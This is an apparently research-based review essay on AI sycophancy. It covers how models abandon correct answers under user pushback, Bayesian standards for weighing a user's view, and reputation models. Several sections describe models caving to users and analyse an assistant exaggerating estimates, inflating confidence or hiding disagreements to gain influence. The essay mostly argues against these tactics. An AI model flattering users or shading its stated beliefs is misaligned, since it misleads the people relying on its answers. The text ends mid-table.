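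People may want something different when they ask for personal advice. In Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment, 500 people each described a personal situation and briefly discussed it with all three versions of the AI, without knowing which was which. Those who chose to continue with the sycophantic version mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. All three versions had the same instructions on tone, so the preference can't be explained by the other two being told to sound colder.

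*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) describes the same division in posts and comments from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users found the praise irritating and wanted the chatbot to get to the point. One user who was building a startup proposed deliberately weak ideas and complained that it approved of them all. But people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often sought affirmation. The researchers found these discussions by searching for words related to sycophancy, so the results don't show how common either attitude is among users in general.

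User ratings are therefore an unreliable guide to how much an assistant should agree. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people slightly preferred the chatbot that improved their accuracy more. But in Bo and colleagues' experiment, students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful even though only one had helped them, and 71% noticed no difference in how agreeable the two were. Several blamed their own questions for the poor results. Students still sensed that they had made more progress with the corrective chatbot, so asking users how the task went may be more informative than asking how they liked the assistant.

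Most of these ratings come from a single session, but Ibrahim and colleagues' trial lasted three weeks. Its 1,364 participants either had 12 conversations about personal matters with one version of the AI or were in a control group that had no AI. Those with the sycophantic version consistently found it more helpful than those with the neutral or challenging versions did, and were more inclined to act on its advice. They also felt more understood by it, and that feeling grew during the trial even though the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations.

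## How far the user's view should move the assistant

In Naveed and Fain's tests, telling an assistant to keep its answer unless it had a good reason to change it made the assistant much more accurate under pressure. But their simulated user always argued for a wrong answer, so an assistant that ignored users completely would have scored well too. Real users are often right, and an assistant that never changes its answer will keep its mistakes even when users correct them.

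### What an opinion is worth

Suppose the assistant is 80% sure of B and learns that a user who is right 70% of the time believes A. By the log-odds rule, its confidence in B should fall to 63%. If the user is right 95% of the time on such questions, it should fall to 17%, and the assistant should accept A. If the user is guessing, it should not change. The assistant should use the user's accuracy on the point in question, because the same person may be guessing about bacteria but nearly always right about how long the rice sat out.

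How far the assistant should move depends on how much more likely the user would be to say "A" if A were right than if B were. For a user who is right 70% of the time, the ratio is 7 to 3, so an assistant that was 80% confident in B should drop to 63% when the user says "A". But someone who has already said "A" will probably say it again whether or not it is right, so the repetition is almost no new evidence. An assistant that counted each repetition as a new opinion would drop to 42% after the first and 24% after the second. The user's displeasure is similarly weak evidence, since people dislike being contradicted whether they are right or wrong.

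The assistant should treat a new reason separately, because it can judge the reason on its merits. If the user adds that the kitchen was close to freezing all night, that should count for more than any number of assurances that the rice is fine.

This standard also implies that a user's opinion should matter most when the assistant is undecided. If a user who is right 70% of the time says an answer is wrong, the assistant's confidence in that answer should fall from 50% to 30%, but from 99% only to 98%.

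### Measuring departures from the standard

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, test whether a model moves too far without needing to know the right answer. They compare the model's stated probabilities with each other:

1. They ask for the probability of some outcome X, such as a negotiation ending in a deal.
2. They ask how likely a piece of evidence E would be if X were true, and if it were false.
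3. They use Bayes' rule to work out what these answers imply about X once E is known:

   P\*(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) / [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not X) × (1 − P(X))]

4. They ask the model directly for the probability of X given E, first with no opinion mentioned, then with a named third person who believes X, then with a user who believes X.

The first measure is the change in log odds when the user, rather than the third person, holds the belief. All six models in the main comparison gave the user extra weight. With one direct question, the shift ranged from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for the very small Llama 3.2 1B. A model starting at 50% would move to 52% with a shift of 0.07 and to 76% with a shift of 1.16.

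The second measure is how much further the user's opinion pushes the model's answer from P\*. When a model had already overreacted to the evidence, the opinion generally increased the error, which follows if it pushes the answer in the same direction. When the model had underreacted, the opinion usually reduced the error. Atwell and colleagues don't count the smaller error as better reasoning, because the model got closer to P\* only by accident.

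The second measure gives a worse score to a model that rightly moves toward a well-informed user, because P\* leaves the user's opinion out. The comparison with a third person is fairer, but it assumes that the user knows no more than a stranger, and people usually know more about their own negotiations. To test the full standard, researchers would also have to ask how likely the user would be to hold this opinion if X were true and if X were false.

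Reducing the extra weight a model gives the user's opinion may also lead it to give more weight to other people's opinions. When Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on its most consistent answers, the extra shift for a user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12. But the shift for a third person's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66, so the total shift for a user's opinion fell only from 1.16 to 0.78.

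### How often models give up right answers

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 200 questions, with the models' reasoning modes switched off. After each first answer, a scripted user pushed a particular answer three times. The table shows how often models ended up endorsing that answer, excluding conversations where they endorsed it from the start.

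| Type of question | Ended on the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Well-established facts | 1.3% |
| Puzzles where one clue rules out the user's answer | 6.4% |
| Puzzles where it takes 4 to 16 clues | 29.7% |
| Exact values for things nobody has measured | 8.0% |
| Contested policies | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

The user was wrong on all the facts and puzzles, but most of the 29.7% came from cases where the model had no right answer to drop. On hard puzzles, models gave in 3.5% of the time when they could reliably solve the puzzle and 35.5% of the time when they could not solve it. By the standard above, a model may be reasonable to give in on a puzzle it cannot solve. A model with no good answer of its own should give some weight to a user who sounds sure, and the models had no way to know that the researchers had scripted the user to be wrong. But a model would be wrong to present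 the user's answer as one it had checked. With maximum reasoning, the two models that Yang and colleagues retested solved nearly all the hard puzzles and never gave in on any.

Repetition and displeasure also had little effect on the models. Of the final concessions, 84% first appeared after the first push, and emotional appeals and fallacious arguments worked slightly less well than plain repetition.

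Older benchmarks reported much higher figures. Batista and Griffiths cite SycEval, a 2025 benchmark that found sycophantic behavior in 58.2% of cases. That figure includes changes toward the right answer, and models went from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found two flaws in SycEval's design. In one test, moving an instruction from the user's objection to the original question reversed a measured difference between two models. Studies since 2023 have also found that models often drop right answers when challenged, but how large the problem appears depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

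Some recent models still often change their answers when the user disagrees. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven models by replaying each conversation with and without the user's objection. On arithmetic problems, a fairly confident contrary opinion made Claude Haiku 4.5 change its answer 68 to 75 percentage points more often. It gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, and it nearly always switched when it showed no working. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation instead. Under most of the polite objections, the share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91%, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. A benchmark that only counts changed answers would not distinguish giving in from recalculating.

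Models also respond differently to different objections. On moral questions, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user just questioned the answer. Across the models, how much one kind of objection moved a model barely predicted how much the other would.

As the standard requires, Huang and Zhang's models gave way much more on moral questions where their own repeated answers were split. Open models seem to do worse at this. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied models with and without post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones when the user objected and named an alternative. Models without post-training rarely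 dropped an answer when the user objected.

### Firmness is not enough

An assistant could meet half of the standard by never changing its answer. Shapira and colleagues compared how often four frontier models adopted an answer when the user suggested it and when it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert. In half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggested one was right.

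| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a credible source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, which accepted most of what anyone told it, but a good source moved Opus 5 little more than an unsupported opinion did. Instructions to resist the user made models less likely to accept good information as well as unsupported opinions. A separate test suggests that seeking the user's approval is not the main cause of sycophancy. Models followed a user's false claim about equally often when told that only an independent grader would see their answer. They seem to give unsupported claims too much weight as evidence.

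*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off from training four small open models. In one case, training Llama 3.1 8B to resist unsupported objections reduced how often it gave up right answers on a fact-checking task by 33 percentage points. But it also reduced how often the model corrected a wrong answer when shown a passage with the evidence, by 54 points. Training for both resistance to unsupported objections and responsiveness to evidence reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

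Even an objection with no content can be useful if it makes the model think again. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, followed every answer from several small open models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Write c for the share of wrong answers the model then corrects and k for the share of right answers it drops. If the model was right on a share q of questions to begin with, the objection helps when

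q < c / (c + k)

When allowed a long reply, the model Qwen3-4B corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. At those rates, accuracy rises only if it starts below 76%. The model started at 66% and gained 5.7 points. When Lee cut its replies short, the gain disappeared. Part of the gain probably came from the chance to reason, since the model had to give its first answer without any reasoning.

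Lee's scripted user objected to every answer, whereas a real user objects more often when the assistant is wrong. In the running example, the user disagrees with 24 of the assistant's 80 right answers and 14 of its 20 wrong ones. If the assistant reconsidered as well as Qwen3-4B, it would have about two fewer right answers after objections to all 100, but nearly three more after this user's 38 objections.

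### Counting the user's view twice

An assistant can follow the standard perfectly and still mislead the user. Suppose again that the user is 70% sure of A and the assistant, judging independently, is 80% sure of B. It takes the user's view into account and correctly reports 63% for B. The user treats this as a fresh second opinion and combines it with their own:

log odds of B = log(0.3 / 0.7) + log(0.63 / 0.37) = −0.85 + 0.54 = −0.31

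That is only 42% for B, so the user keeps A. They have counted their own opinion twice, once directly and once through the assistant.

| What the assistant reports | User's final belief in B | User's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, its view before hearing the user | 63% | B |
| 63%, without saying that this includes the user's view | 42% | A |
| 63%, saying that this already includes the user's view | 63% | B |

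If this happened on every question in the running example, the user would never switch answers and would stay at 70% accuracy, when they could have reached 80%. Agreement would also make them overconfident. When the user and the assistant both favor A, A has a 90% chance of being right, but a user who added their own opinion to a reported 90% would feel 96% sure.

The trap affects disagreements where the assistant's independent confidence is between 70% and about 84%. Below that range the user should keep A anyway, and above it the disagreement is strong enough to change the user's answer despite the double counting. Real users don't add up log odds, but they tend to discount advice, and they may well discount a figure that the assistant has already moved toward their view.

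The assistant should therefore give both figures, 80% for B before considering the user's view and 63% after. Users can combine the first figure with their own opinion or adopt the second. The first is useful only if the user's view did not influence it. A model that has already read the opinion may only be estimating the answer it would have given otherwise, so it is safer to run the question separately with the opinion removed, as Atwell and colleagues do in their no-opinion condition.

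### People anchor their human advisors too

People create the same problem when they ask each other for advice. For example, someone might ask how long a project will take and then add, "Do you think 8 weeks is enough time?" (OBHDP, 2024). That number can anchor the advisor's estimate. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, found that people include such anchors in 20–50% of requests for numerical advice. They do it more when they want to make a good impression and less when they are trying not to influence the advisor. Once the advisor is anchored, averaging the two people's estimates helps less because the estimates share errors.

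Advice could become much less useful if the advisor first moves it toward the user's view. Suppose an advisor's typical error is a third of the user's, and the user moves halfway toward the advice. With independent advice, the user's squared error falls to 28% of its original level. If the advisor has already moved halfway toward the user's number, it falls only to 57%.

The common advice to think a question through before asking anyone else can backfire, according to *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (*Social Psychological and Personality Science*, 2025). In its two studies, with 2,109 people, those who had engaged more deeply with a decision were more likely to share their conclusion when they asked for advice, apparently because it was on their minds. Someone who has spent an hour on a problem may similarly put their answer in the first message to an assistant. That answer may be useful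 evidence, but the assistant needs to keep it separate from its own estimate.

### Ways to disagree

Once the assistant decides the user is probably wrong, it can say so directly, give a reason, ask a question or offer a counterexample.

Some evidence supports correcting users directly. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), 300 speakers of English, German or Chinese rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading replies from language models. The replies answered a student who had repeated the statement while asking for study resources. Among English and German speakers, only replies that called the statement wrong reliably lowered its rating, while hints and qualifications did not, with or without an affirmation first. Among Chinese speakers, only affirmation followed by indirect pushback had a significant effect. This group was also better educated on average, so language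 may not explain the difference.

Even after reading a direct contradiction, English speakers rated the false statements inaccurate only 47% of the time and German speakers 44%, compared with 29% for both groups after indirect pushback. The correction was easy to miss, because replies to such requests averaged 47 lines, of which only two or three pushed back. Models also seldom contradicted the statement outright, typically doing so in fewer than half of the replies that pushed back.

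Jones and colleagues found that giving reasons makes an AI's disagreement more persuasive, even when the AI is wrong. Reasons seem most useful when the user can check them. In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle study, for example, precise descriptions helped people catch wrong moves.

The evidence on questions is weaker. Lee's "Are you sure?" shows that a question can make a model reconsider, but people could respond differently. Users might well take a gentle question as a hint, and hints did not work in the study of false statements. A question makes more sense when the user knows something the assistant needs, such as how cold the kitchen was, because the answer could change the assistant's mind as well as the user's.

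Counterexamples seem better at making people doubt a wrong answer than at leading them to the right one. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, counterexamples lowered people's confidence but did not clearly help them find the rule. This makes sense, because a counterexample rules out the user's guess without showing which of the other possible answers is right.

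## Whether to shade advice to gain influence

Most users will move only part of the way toward an assistant's answer, however it words a disagreement. An assistant that expects this could shade its advice, which means saying something other than what it believes so that the user ends up closer to the truth. It could exaggerate its answer, overstate its confidence, or agree now in the hope of having more influence later.

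### Exaggerating the answer

Suppose a user guesses that a renovation will take 100 hours of work, and the assistant's estimate is 160. If the assistant's typical error is a third of the user's, the best combined answer gives its estimate a weight of 0.9, which comes to 154 hours. A user who gives advice a weight of 0.37 will settle on 122. To bring this user to 154, the assistant would have to say

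100 + (154 − 100) / 0.37 = 246

Liu and Sinchaisri derive the same rule from a general model of an advisor who wants the user's final decision to match a target. They assume the user takes the advisor's number at face value and never tries to work out what the advisor really thinks.

Exaggeration stops helping if the user works out the rule. The user can then convert 246 back into 154, give that a weight of 0.37, and settle on 120. To get the user to settle on 154, the assistant would have to say about 495, and that would work only until the user learned to correct for it too.

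Another problem is that people may give advice less weight when it is very far from their own answer. The evidence for this is mixed, but if the weight fell to 0.25 when the assistant said 246, the user would settle on 137. To bring the user to 154, the assistant would then have to say 316, which is even further from the user's own answer.

Exaggerating advice could make answers worse even if the average weight stayed at 0.37, because people differ in how much they use advice. In the earlier split, for example, 40% of answers ignore the advice, 46% go halfway and 14% adopt it.

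| Response to the advice | Share of answers | Final answer if the assistant says 160 | Final answer if it says 246 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 40% | 100 | 100 |
| Go halfway | 46% | 130 | 173 |
| Adopt it | 14% | 160 | 246 |
| Average | | 122 | 154 |

The average is now exactly right, although none of the individual answers are. The typical distance from 154 (the square root of the average squared distance) rises from 38 hours to 50, mostly because the people who trusted the assistant completely are now 92 hours too high. The best single number to give this group is about 178, which only reduces the typical distance from 38 hours to 37.

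The assistant also has to be right about its own accuracy. If it believes it is three times as accurate as the user but is only equally accurate, honest advice given a weight of 0.37 leaves 53% of the user's original squared error. Exaggerating until the user gives its estimate a weight of 0.9 leaves 82%. Exaggeration removes the protection that discounting gives people against advisors who overrate themselves.

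The closest experimental test is Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting game, although it adjusted one AI's advice to offset a second AI's error rather than people's discounting of advice. When the second AI's forecast was too low by some amount, the first AI's was too high by the same amount, so averaging the two gave exactly the right answer. Participants' average error was 24.9 with this policy and 30.3 with unadjusted advice, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The policy also used the correct outcome, which a real advisor would not know. Participants still made errors, partly because they kept some weight on their own first forecast.

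In their model, an assistant that doesn't know whether the user will consult another AI can't choose one number that works in both cases, because a number that cancels the other AI's error misleads a user who never sees the other AI's answer.

### Overstating confidence

An assistant can also give the same answer but sound more confident in it. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* that this could make people's final answers more accurate.

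They began with data from about 250 people doing one of four tasks: dating paintings, recognizing American cities, spotting sarcasm and guessing incomes from census data. Each task had 32 two-choice questions. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

The researchers trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would respond to the advice and another to predict how far they would move. They then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would make these simulated people most accurate:

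log odds shown = α × original log odds + β

Here the log odds are for the answer the AI favors, α stretches its confidence, and β sets the minimum confidence it shows. With β = 1, for example, the AI would never show less than 73% confidence. The best setting had a large β, so the AI looked fairly confident even when it held an opinion weakly.

In a new experiment with 50 Americans per task, the researchers randomly gave some participants this inflated advice instead of the unmodified version. The inflated advice improved accuracy more on nearly all the tasks. Among British participants, who did two of the tasks, it raised final accuracy by an average of 5.2 points compared with the unmodified advice. The gain was statistically significant when the researchers pooled the two countries (p = 0.009).

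In the joint-accuracy model, if sounding surer raises both uptake rates, u and v, by the same amount k, J rises by k(q − p). Overconfidence therefore helps if the assistant is more accurate than the user and hurts if it is less accurate. The table applies this to the four tasks.

| Task | People alone (p) | Advice (q) | Predicted gain if u and v both rise by 10 points | Measured gain in Britain |
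|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 90.1% | 2.6 points | 8.5 points |
| Cities | 70.7% | 87.5% | 1.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Census incomes | 70.1% | 78.1% | 0.8 points | Not tested |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% | 0.5 points | Not tested |

In the American results, gains were also larger on paintings and cities, where the advice was most accurate. But Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts, who might know more than the AI. They also gave participants no feedback on individual questions and assumed that people would not adapt.

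Later work is less favorable to shading. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people identified cities from photos with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average stated confidence was 60% (underconfident), 70% (calibrated) or 80% (overconfident), depending on the group. The calibrated AI raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points, the overconfident one by 7.2 and the underconfident one by 6.5. People followed the overconfident AI's wrong advice more often (41% against 28%), and only 26% of them noticed that it was overconfident.

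The two studies' results may differ because Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted the distortion to a model of how people respond, while Li and colleagues' AI was simply overconfident. If users accept any answer above a certain stated confidence, inflating the figures will lead them to accept more wrong answers.

Being caught shading advice does harm too. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told people about the AI's miscalibration and gave them feedback during a practice phase. This time, 74% recognized the overconfident AI as overconfident. They followed less of its wrong advice, but they also trusted its predictions less, though these were as accurate as before, and rejected more of its good advice, so their results were no better overall.

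Users who learn to correct for an AI's overconfidence may also misread its honest uncertainty. The fitted averages from Li and Steyvers imply that people at first took a stated 60% to mean a 71% chance, but after 50 trials with an overconfident AI they took it to mean about one chance in three. That was a sensible reading of that AI, but it left the AI no way to express mild support for an answer.

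Inflated confidence can even reduce an assistant's influence by making the user more confident too. *As Confidence Aligns* found that people whose self-confidence had risen this way relied more on their own decisions. A possible alternative is to make the AI's confidence fit better with the user's. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) shows in theory that perfect alignment between the two makes the best decision rule easier to learn.

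### Agreeing now to be heard later

An assistant might hide some of its disagreements to build up trust, so that the user listens when it does object. In the running example, where the user is right 70% of the time and the assistant 80%, voicing every disagreement adds 5.4 points to the user's accuracy. If the assistant hides half of them, the other half must do twice as much good:

0.24u − 0.14v = 2 × 0.054

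If people still accept 20% of the assistant's mistaken disagreements, the share of correct disagreements they accept has to rise from 34% to 56%. If trust raises both shares by the same amount, each has to rise by 54 percentage points.

| Disagreements hidden | Uptake of correct disagreement needed, if v stays at 20% | Rise needed if u and v rise equally |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 6 points |
| 25% | 41% | 18 points |
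| 50% | 56% | 54 points |
| 75% | Impossible | Impossible |

Hiding a few disagreements could therefore be worthwhile if it increased the assistant's influence even a little, but hiding half would be worthwhile only if it increased that influence enormously. Jones and colleagues measured one of the largest effects of an advisor's record. When people had feedback, they relied on the AI's advice 67% of the time if it had been right in every earlier conversation, and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. That difference of 46 points is still less than the 54 needed to justify hiding half. It also came from accuracy, because both AIs had agreed with people equally often.

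In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had 20 doctors diagnose 30 cases each with help from a simulated AI. After each case, the doctors learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses that contradicted their own, compared with 40% otherwise. When trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% at lower levels. So u was 28 percentage points higher when trust was not low, and v was 18 points higher when trust was high.

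Suppose an assistant gained both of these increases by hiding half its disagreements. In the running example, u would rise to 62% and v to 38%, and joint accuracy would be 74.8%. An assistant that hid nothing and gained no trust would do slightly better, at 75.4%. The real benefit of agreeing is probably much smaller than this assumes, because the doctors' trust depended partly on seeing whether the AI was right. The figures are also correlations, so they may overstate the effect of trust.

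The best version of this strategy would be temporary. Suppose an assistant hides half its disagreements for 100 questions and voices every disagreement after that. During those 100 questions, the user acts on mistakes the assistant chose not to mention and makes about 2.7 fewer correct decisions. If the added trust then raised both uptake rates by ten points permanently, the user would recover the loss after about 270 more questions. But trust based on agreement is unlikely to last once the agreement stops. If it follows the running average of credit described earlier, half the advantage is gone after another 100 questions, and recovering the loss takes about 1,360 questions.

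### Why reputation rewards agreement

Some economic models of advisors who care about their reputation show how rational people can end up with advisors who agree with them. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) consider news sources whose quality readers are unsure of. Readers reasonably think better of a source when it reports what they already believe is likely, so a source that wants to seem reliable has a reason to slant its reports toward their beliefs.

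For example, suppose a user is 80% sure of X and thinks an assistant is equally likely to be an expert who is always right or a fool who guesses at random. The user assumes both would report honestly. If the assistant says X, the chance that it is an expert rises from 50% to 62%. If it says not-X, the chance falls to 29%. An expert assistant that knows X is false will therefore look more like an expert if it agrees with the user.

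This changes if the user may later learn the truth. If X turns out to be false, an assistant that said so looks 67% likely to be an expert, while one that agreed with X is shown not to be an expert. With these numbers, honesty is better for the assistant's expected reputation if the user has more than about a one in three chance of learning the truth. Gentzkow and Shapiro likewise find that sources slant less when readers are more likely to learn the truth.

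*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) describes an employee whose boss evaluates their work by comparing it with her own impressions. The employee has some idea of what the boss thinks and gains by moving their report toward it, even though she wants the truth. Tying pay more closely to her evaluations encourages effort but makes the reports less honest, so a firm may prefer weaker incentives. Training an assistant on users' ratings creates a similar problem when users give higher ratings to answers that fit their own beliefs.

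Even an advisor with good intentions may shade their advice to gain influence. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) models an advisor who wants exactly what the decision-maker wants, but whom the decision-maker suspects of favoring one option. The advisor may avoid recommending that option, even when it is best, so that the decision-maker will trust their future advice. If the advisor cares enough about the future, their present advice conveys no information.

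In the rice example, suppose the user suspects that the assistant is overcautious. The assistant might think the rice is unsafe but say it is fine, so that the user will take its next warning seriously. If users expect this, they learn nothing when it tells them food is safe. The assistant has then made its current advice uninformative to protect the value of its later advice, which it will have the same reason to distort.

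### Advice for someone who may not follow it

Sometimes an assistant should recommend something other than the ideal action, because the user probably won't follow the whole plan. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, study this for a series of decisions. They write θ for adherence, the chance that the person follows a given piece of advice:

what the person does = θ × (recommended policy) + (1 − θ) × (usual policy)

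One of the paper's examples can be read as a doctor choosing between a familiar treatment and a new one. The familiar treatment is worth 0.50, and the new one is worth 0.55, but only if the doctor also takes the right second step. The doctor's usual second step would be harmful. If the doctor follows each recommendation half the time, recommending the new treatment gives an expected value of 0.275, which is much worse than giving no advice. Recommending the new treatment is worthwhile only if the doctor follows more than 95% of recommendations.

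Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that when a person only partly follows advice designed for perfect compliance, the result can be arbitrarily worse than their usual practice. But partial compliance can also help when the person's habits correct a flaw in the recommended plan.

They also describe a successful use of this idea in Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm recommended a box for each order and workers sometimes overruled it. Researchers changed the recommendations for orders where they expected workers to overrule the algorithm. Workers then overruled it 19.3% less often and took 4.5% less time to pack.

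Chen and colleagues allow adherence to vary with the situation and the advice. Their algorithm starts with the estimate that people will follow all advice, and lowers its estimates as they refuse. In one version, each piece of advice carries a penalty, and the machine gives advice only if following its best plan from then on would improve the expected outcome by at least that much. Otherwise the person decides without advice.

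Adjusting a recommendation in this way doesn't have to be dishonest, because which treatment the doctor should start depends on what the doctor will do next. An estimate of how many hours a renovation will take is different, since the user's trust in the assistant doesn't change how long the work takes. The assistant can also explain its reasoning by saying, "The new treatment is better if you can commit to the second step. Otherwise, I'd stay with the one you know."

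### Is shading dishonest?

The case for shading is that it may leave people with more accurate beliefs than the literal truth would. If people hear "90%" and act as though it meant 80%, saying "90%" when the chance is 80% might lead them to act on the correct figure. Nizri and colleagues adjusted their forecasts for this reason, though they did not test whether people's decisions improved. Vodrahalli and colleagues similarly suggest viewing inflated confidence as a nudge that helps people absorb the information.

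But the user asked for the assistant's estimate, and 246 hours is not what the assistant estimates. The user might also use the number in a way the assistant didn't foresee, such as entering it in a budget or sending it to a contractor, who has no first guess of 100 to average it with. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI can mislead users, and say their methods are not currently suitable for practical use.

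Some users might consent to a small distortion in advice if it improved their decisions, but telling them about it would undo most of the benefit, because they would start to correct for it. A useful test is whether the advice would still work if the user knew how the assistant had chosen it. Exaggeration and strategic agreement fail this test, but a recommendation that openly allows for what the user is likely to do passes it.

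Users might also fail to notice the distortion, since people often don't learn how reliable an assistant is without feedback. That makes shading more effective but also more dangerous, because users who can't check the answers can't tell when the assistant is exaggerating a mistake.

Users differ in how much weight they give advice, and personalization could reduce that problem. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) argues that advisors should learn how likely each person is to accept a piece of advice. But to shade an answer, the assistant would need a good estimate of how this user will respond to it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer users' trust from their past interactions, and their best method's estimates correlated at only 0.51 with the trust users reported. Personalized exaggeration would also mean telling two people different things about the same renovation, which they would discover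 if they compared answers.

An honest assistant can try to correct the user's weighting directly. It could say that it estimates 160 hours, that its estimates for jobs like this have typically been three times as close as people's first guesses, and that it would therefore plan for about 154. The user may still discount this, but they can see the reason for moving further and judge whether to believe it.

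An assistant can also change how much evidence it shows. When users' trust was low, Srinivasan and Thomason's assistant added an explanation supporting its answer. When trust was high, it added reasons why the answer might be wrong. They tested this on science questions with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B. When trust was very low or very high and the user and model initially disagreed, users' final accuracy rose from 58.4% to 67.8%. They oppose using such methods to misrepresent what the AI believes.

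Another of their experiments did include a small pretense. When trust was low, the screen displayed "AI is thinking" for ten seconds before showing the answer, although the AI was doing no extra reasoning. This did not make users noticeably better at deciding when to follow the AI's advice. When trust was high, making users wait ten seconds before submitting their final answer did help.

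## Changing the order of judgment instead of the amount of agreement

In the running example, a typical user with an honest, independent assistant is right 75.4% of the time, but would be right 80% of the time by always following the assistant. Most of the shortfall comes from how users respond to disagreement, so changing how often the assistant disagrees can't recover much of it. Another option is to change who judges the question and when, so that people don't have to weigh advice that contradicts them.

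### Letting a second person settle disagreements

Berger and colleagues tested a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree on their ten datasets:

1. A person and an AI judge the case separately, and neither sees the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without AI advice, and that answer is final.

For yes/no questions, this is a majority vote between two people and an AI, except that the second person votes only when needed. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, derive its accuracy when everyone's errors are independent:

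accuracy = pq + p(1 − q)p + (1 − p)qp

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other terms cover disagreements, which are resolved correctly if the second person, who is also right with probability p, sides with whichever was right. The table applies this to the running example.

| Procedure | Accuracy | People needed per question |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 70% | 1 |
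| One person with AI advice, at the pooled uptake rates | 75.4% | 1 |
| Three people, with the third voting only if the others disagree | 78.4% | 2.42 |
| AI alone | 80% | 0 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 82.6% | 1.38 |

The tree can be more accurate than the AI alone because both people must disagree with the AI to overrule it. Two people who are each right 70% of the time are right in 84% of the cases where they agree. The tree therefore improves on any AI that is less than 84% accurate, as long as the errors are independent.

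The tree was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points when pooled. In four of the ten, the uncertainty range for the difference included zero. The share of cases in which the tree needed a second person ranged from 20% (experts viewing colonoscopy videos) to 49% (spotting fake hotel reviews). The tree also did better than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, though in three of those 11, people saw the explanation without the AI's verdict.

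The researchers simulated the tiebreaker by combining existing answers from people who had judged the same cases without AI. A real tiebreaker who knew that a colleague and an AI had disagreed might be more careful, or might guess which answer came from the AI. The tree also uses up to half an extra person per case on average, so part of its advantage in the comparison comes from additional human work.

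### Why it beats advice

The AI disagreed with the first person in about 34 of every 100 cases. It was right in 21 of those and wrong in 13. The table shows what happened in those 34 cases.

| Who settled the disagreement | Sided with a correct AI | Rejected a wrong AI |
|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| A second person, judging alone | 71% | 47% |

Tiebreakers were much worse than people with advice at rejecting the AI's mistakes, probably because a case that misleads an AI often misleads people too. But the AI was right in most disagreements, so the tree still did better overall. At these rates, people with advice settle about 17.5 of the 34 disagreements correctly, and tiebreakers settle 21.

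Nearly all of the improvement comes from tiebreakers being less reluctant than people receiving advice to accept the AI's answer. In the earlier signal detection model, tiebreakers have a discrimination (d′) of about 0.48, hardly better than the 0.43 of advised people. Their response bias (c) is −0.31 instead of 0.63, which means they lean slightly toward the AI's answer, while advised people lean heavily against it. A second person doesn't have this reluctance because they have no first answer to defend.

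Following the AI in every disagreement would also have settled 21 of the 34 correctly, so on these averages the tree is about as accurate as the AI alone, at 77%. In their separate paper on the tree, Berger and colleagues found it less accurate than the AI alone in all six datasets. It still beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 points and needed 28–44% fewer human judgments. The tree's main advantage is that a person approves every decision without the usual loss of accuracy.

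### When it fails

The tree depends on the tiebreaker, a second person, being good at the task. People judging the hotel reviews were right only 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87%. The tree still did 6.7 points better than advice there when people saw only the AI's verdict, because they made little use of it. When the display also stated the AI's accuracy, advice did 6 points better than the tree.

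In five datasets, the same people judged cases with and without advice, which shows how much the choice of tiebreaker matters. The researchers divided these people into thirds by their accuracy without advice. The table shows how many points the tree gained or lost compared with AI advice.

| First person | Weak tiebreaker | Average tiebreaker | Strong tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
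| Average | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
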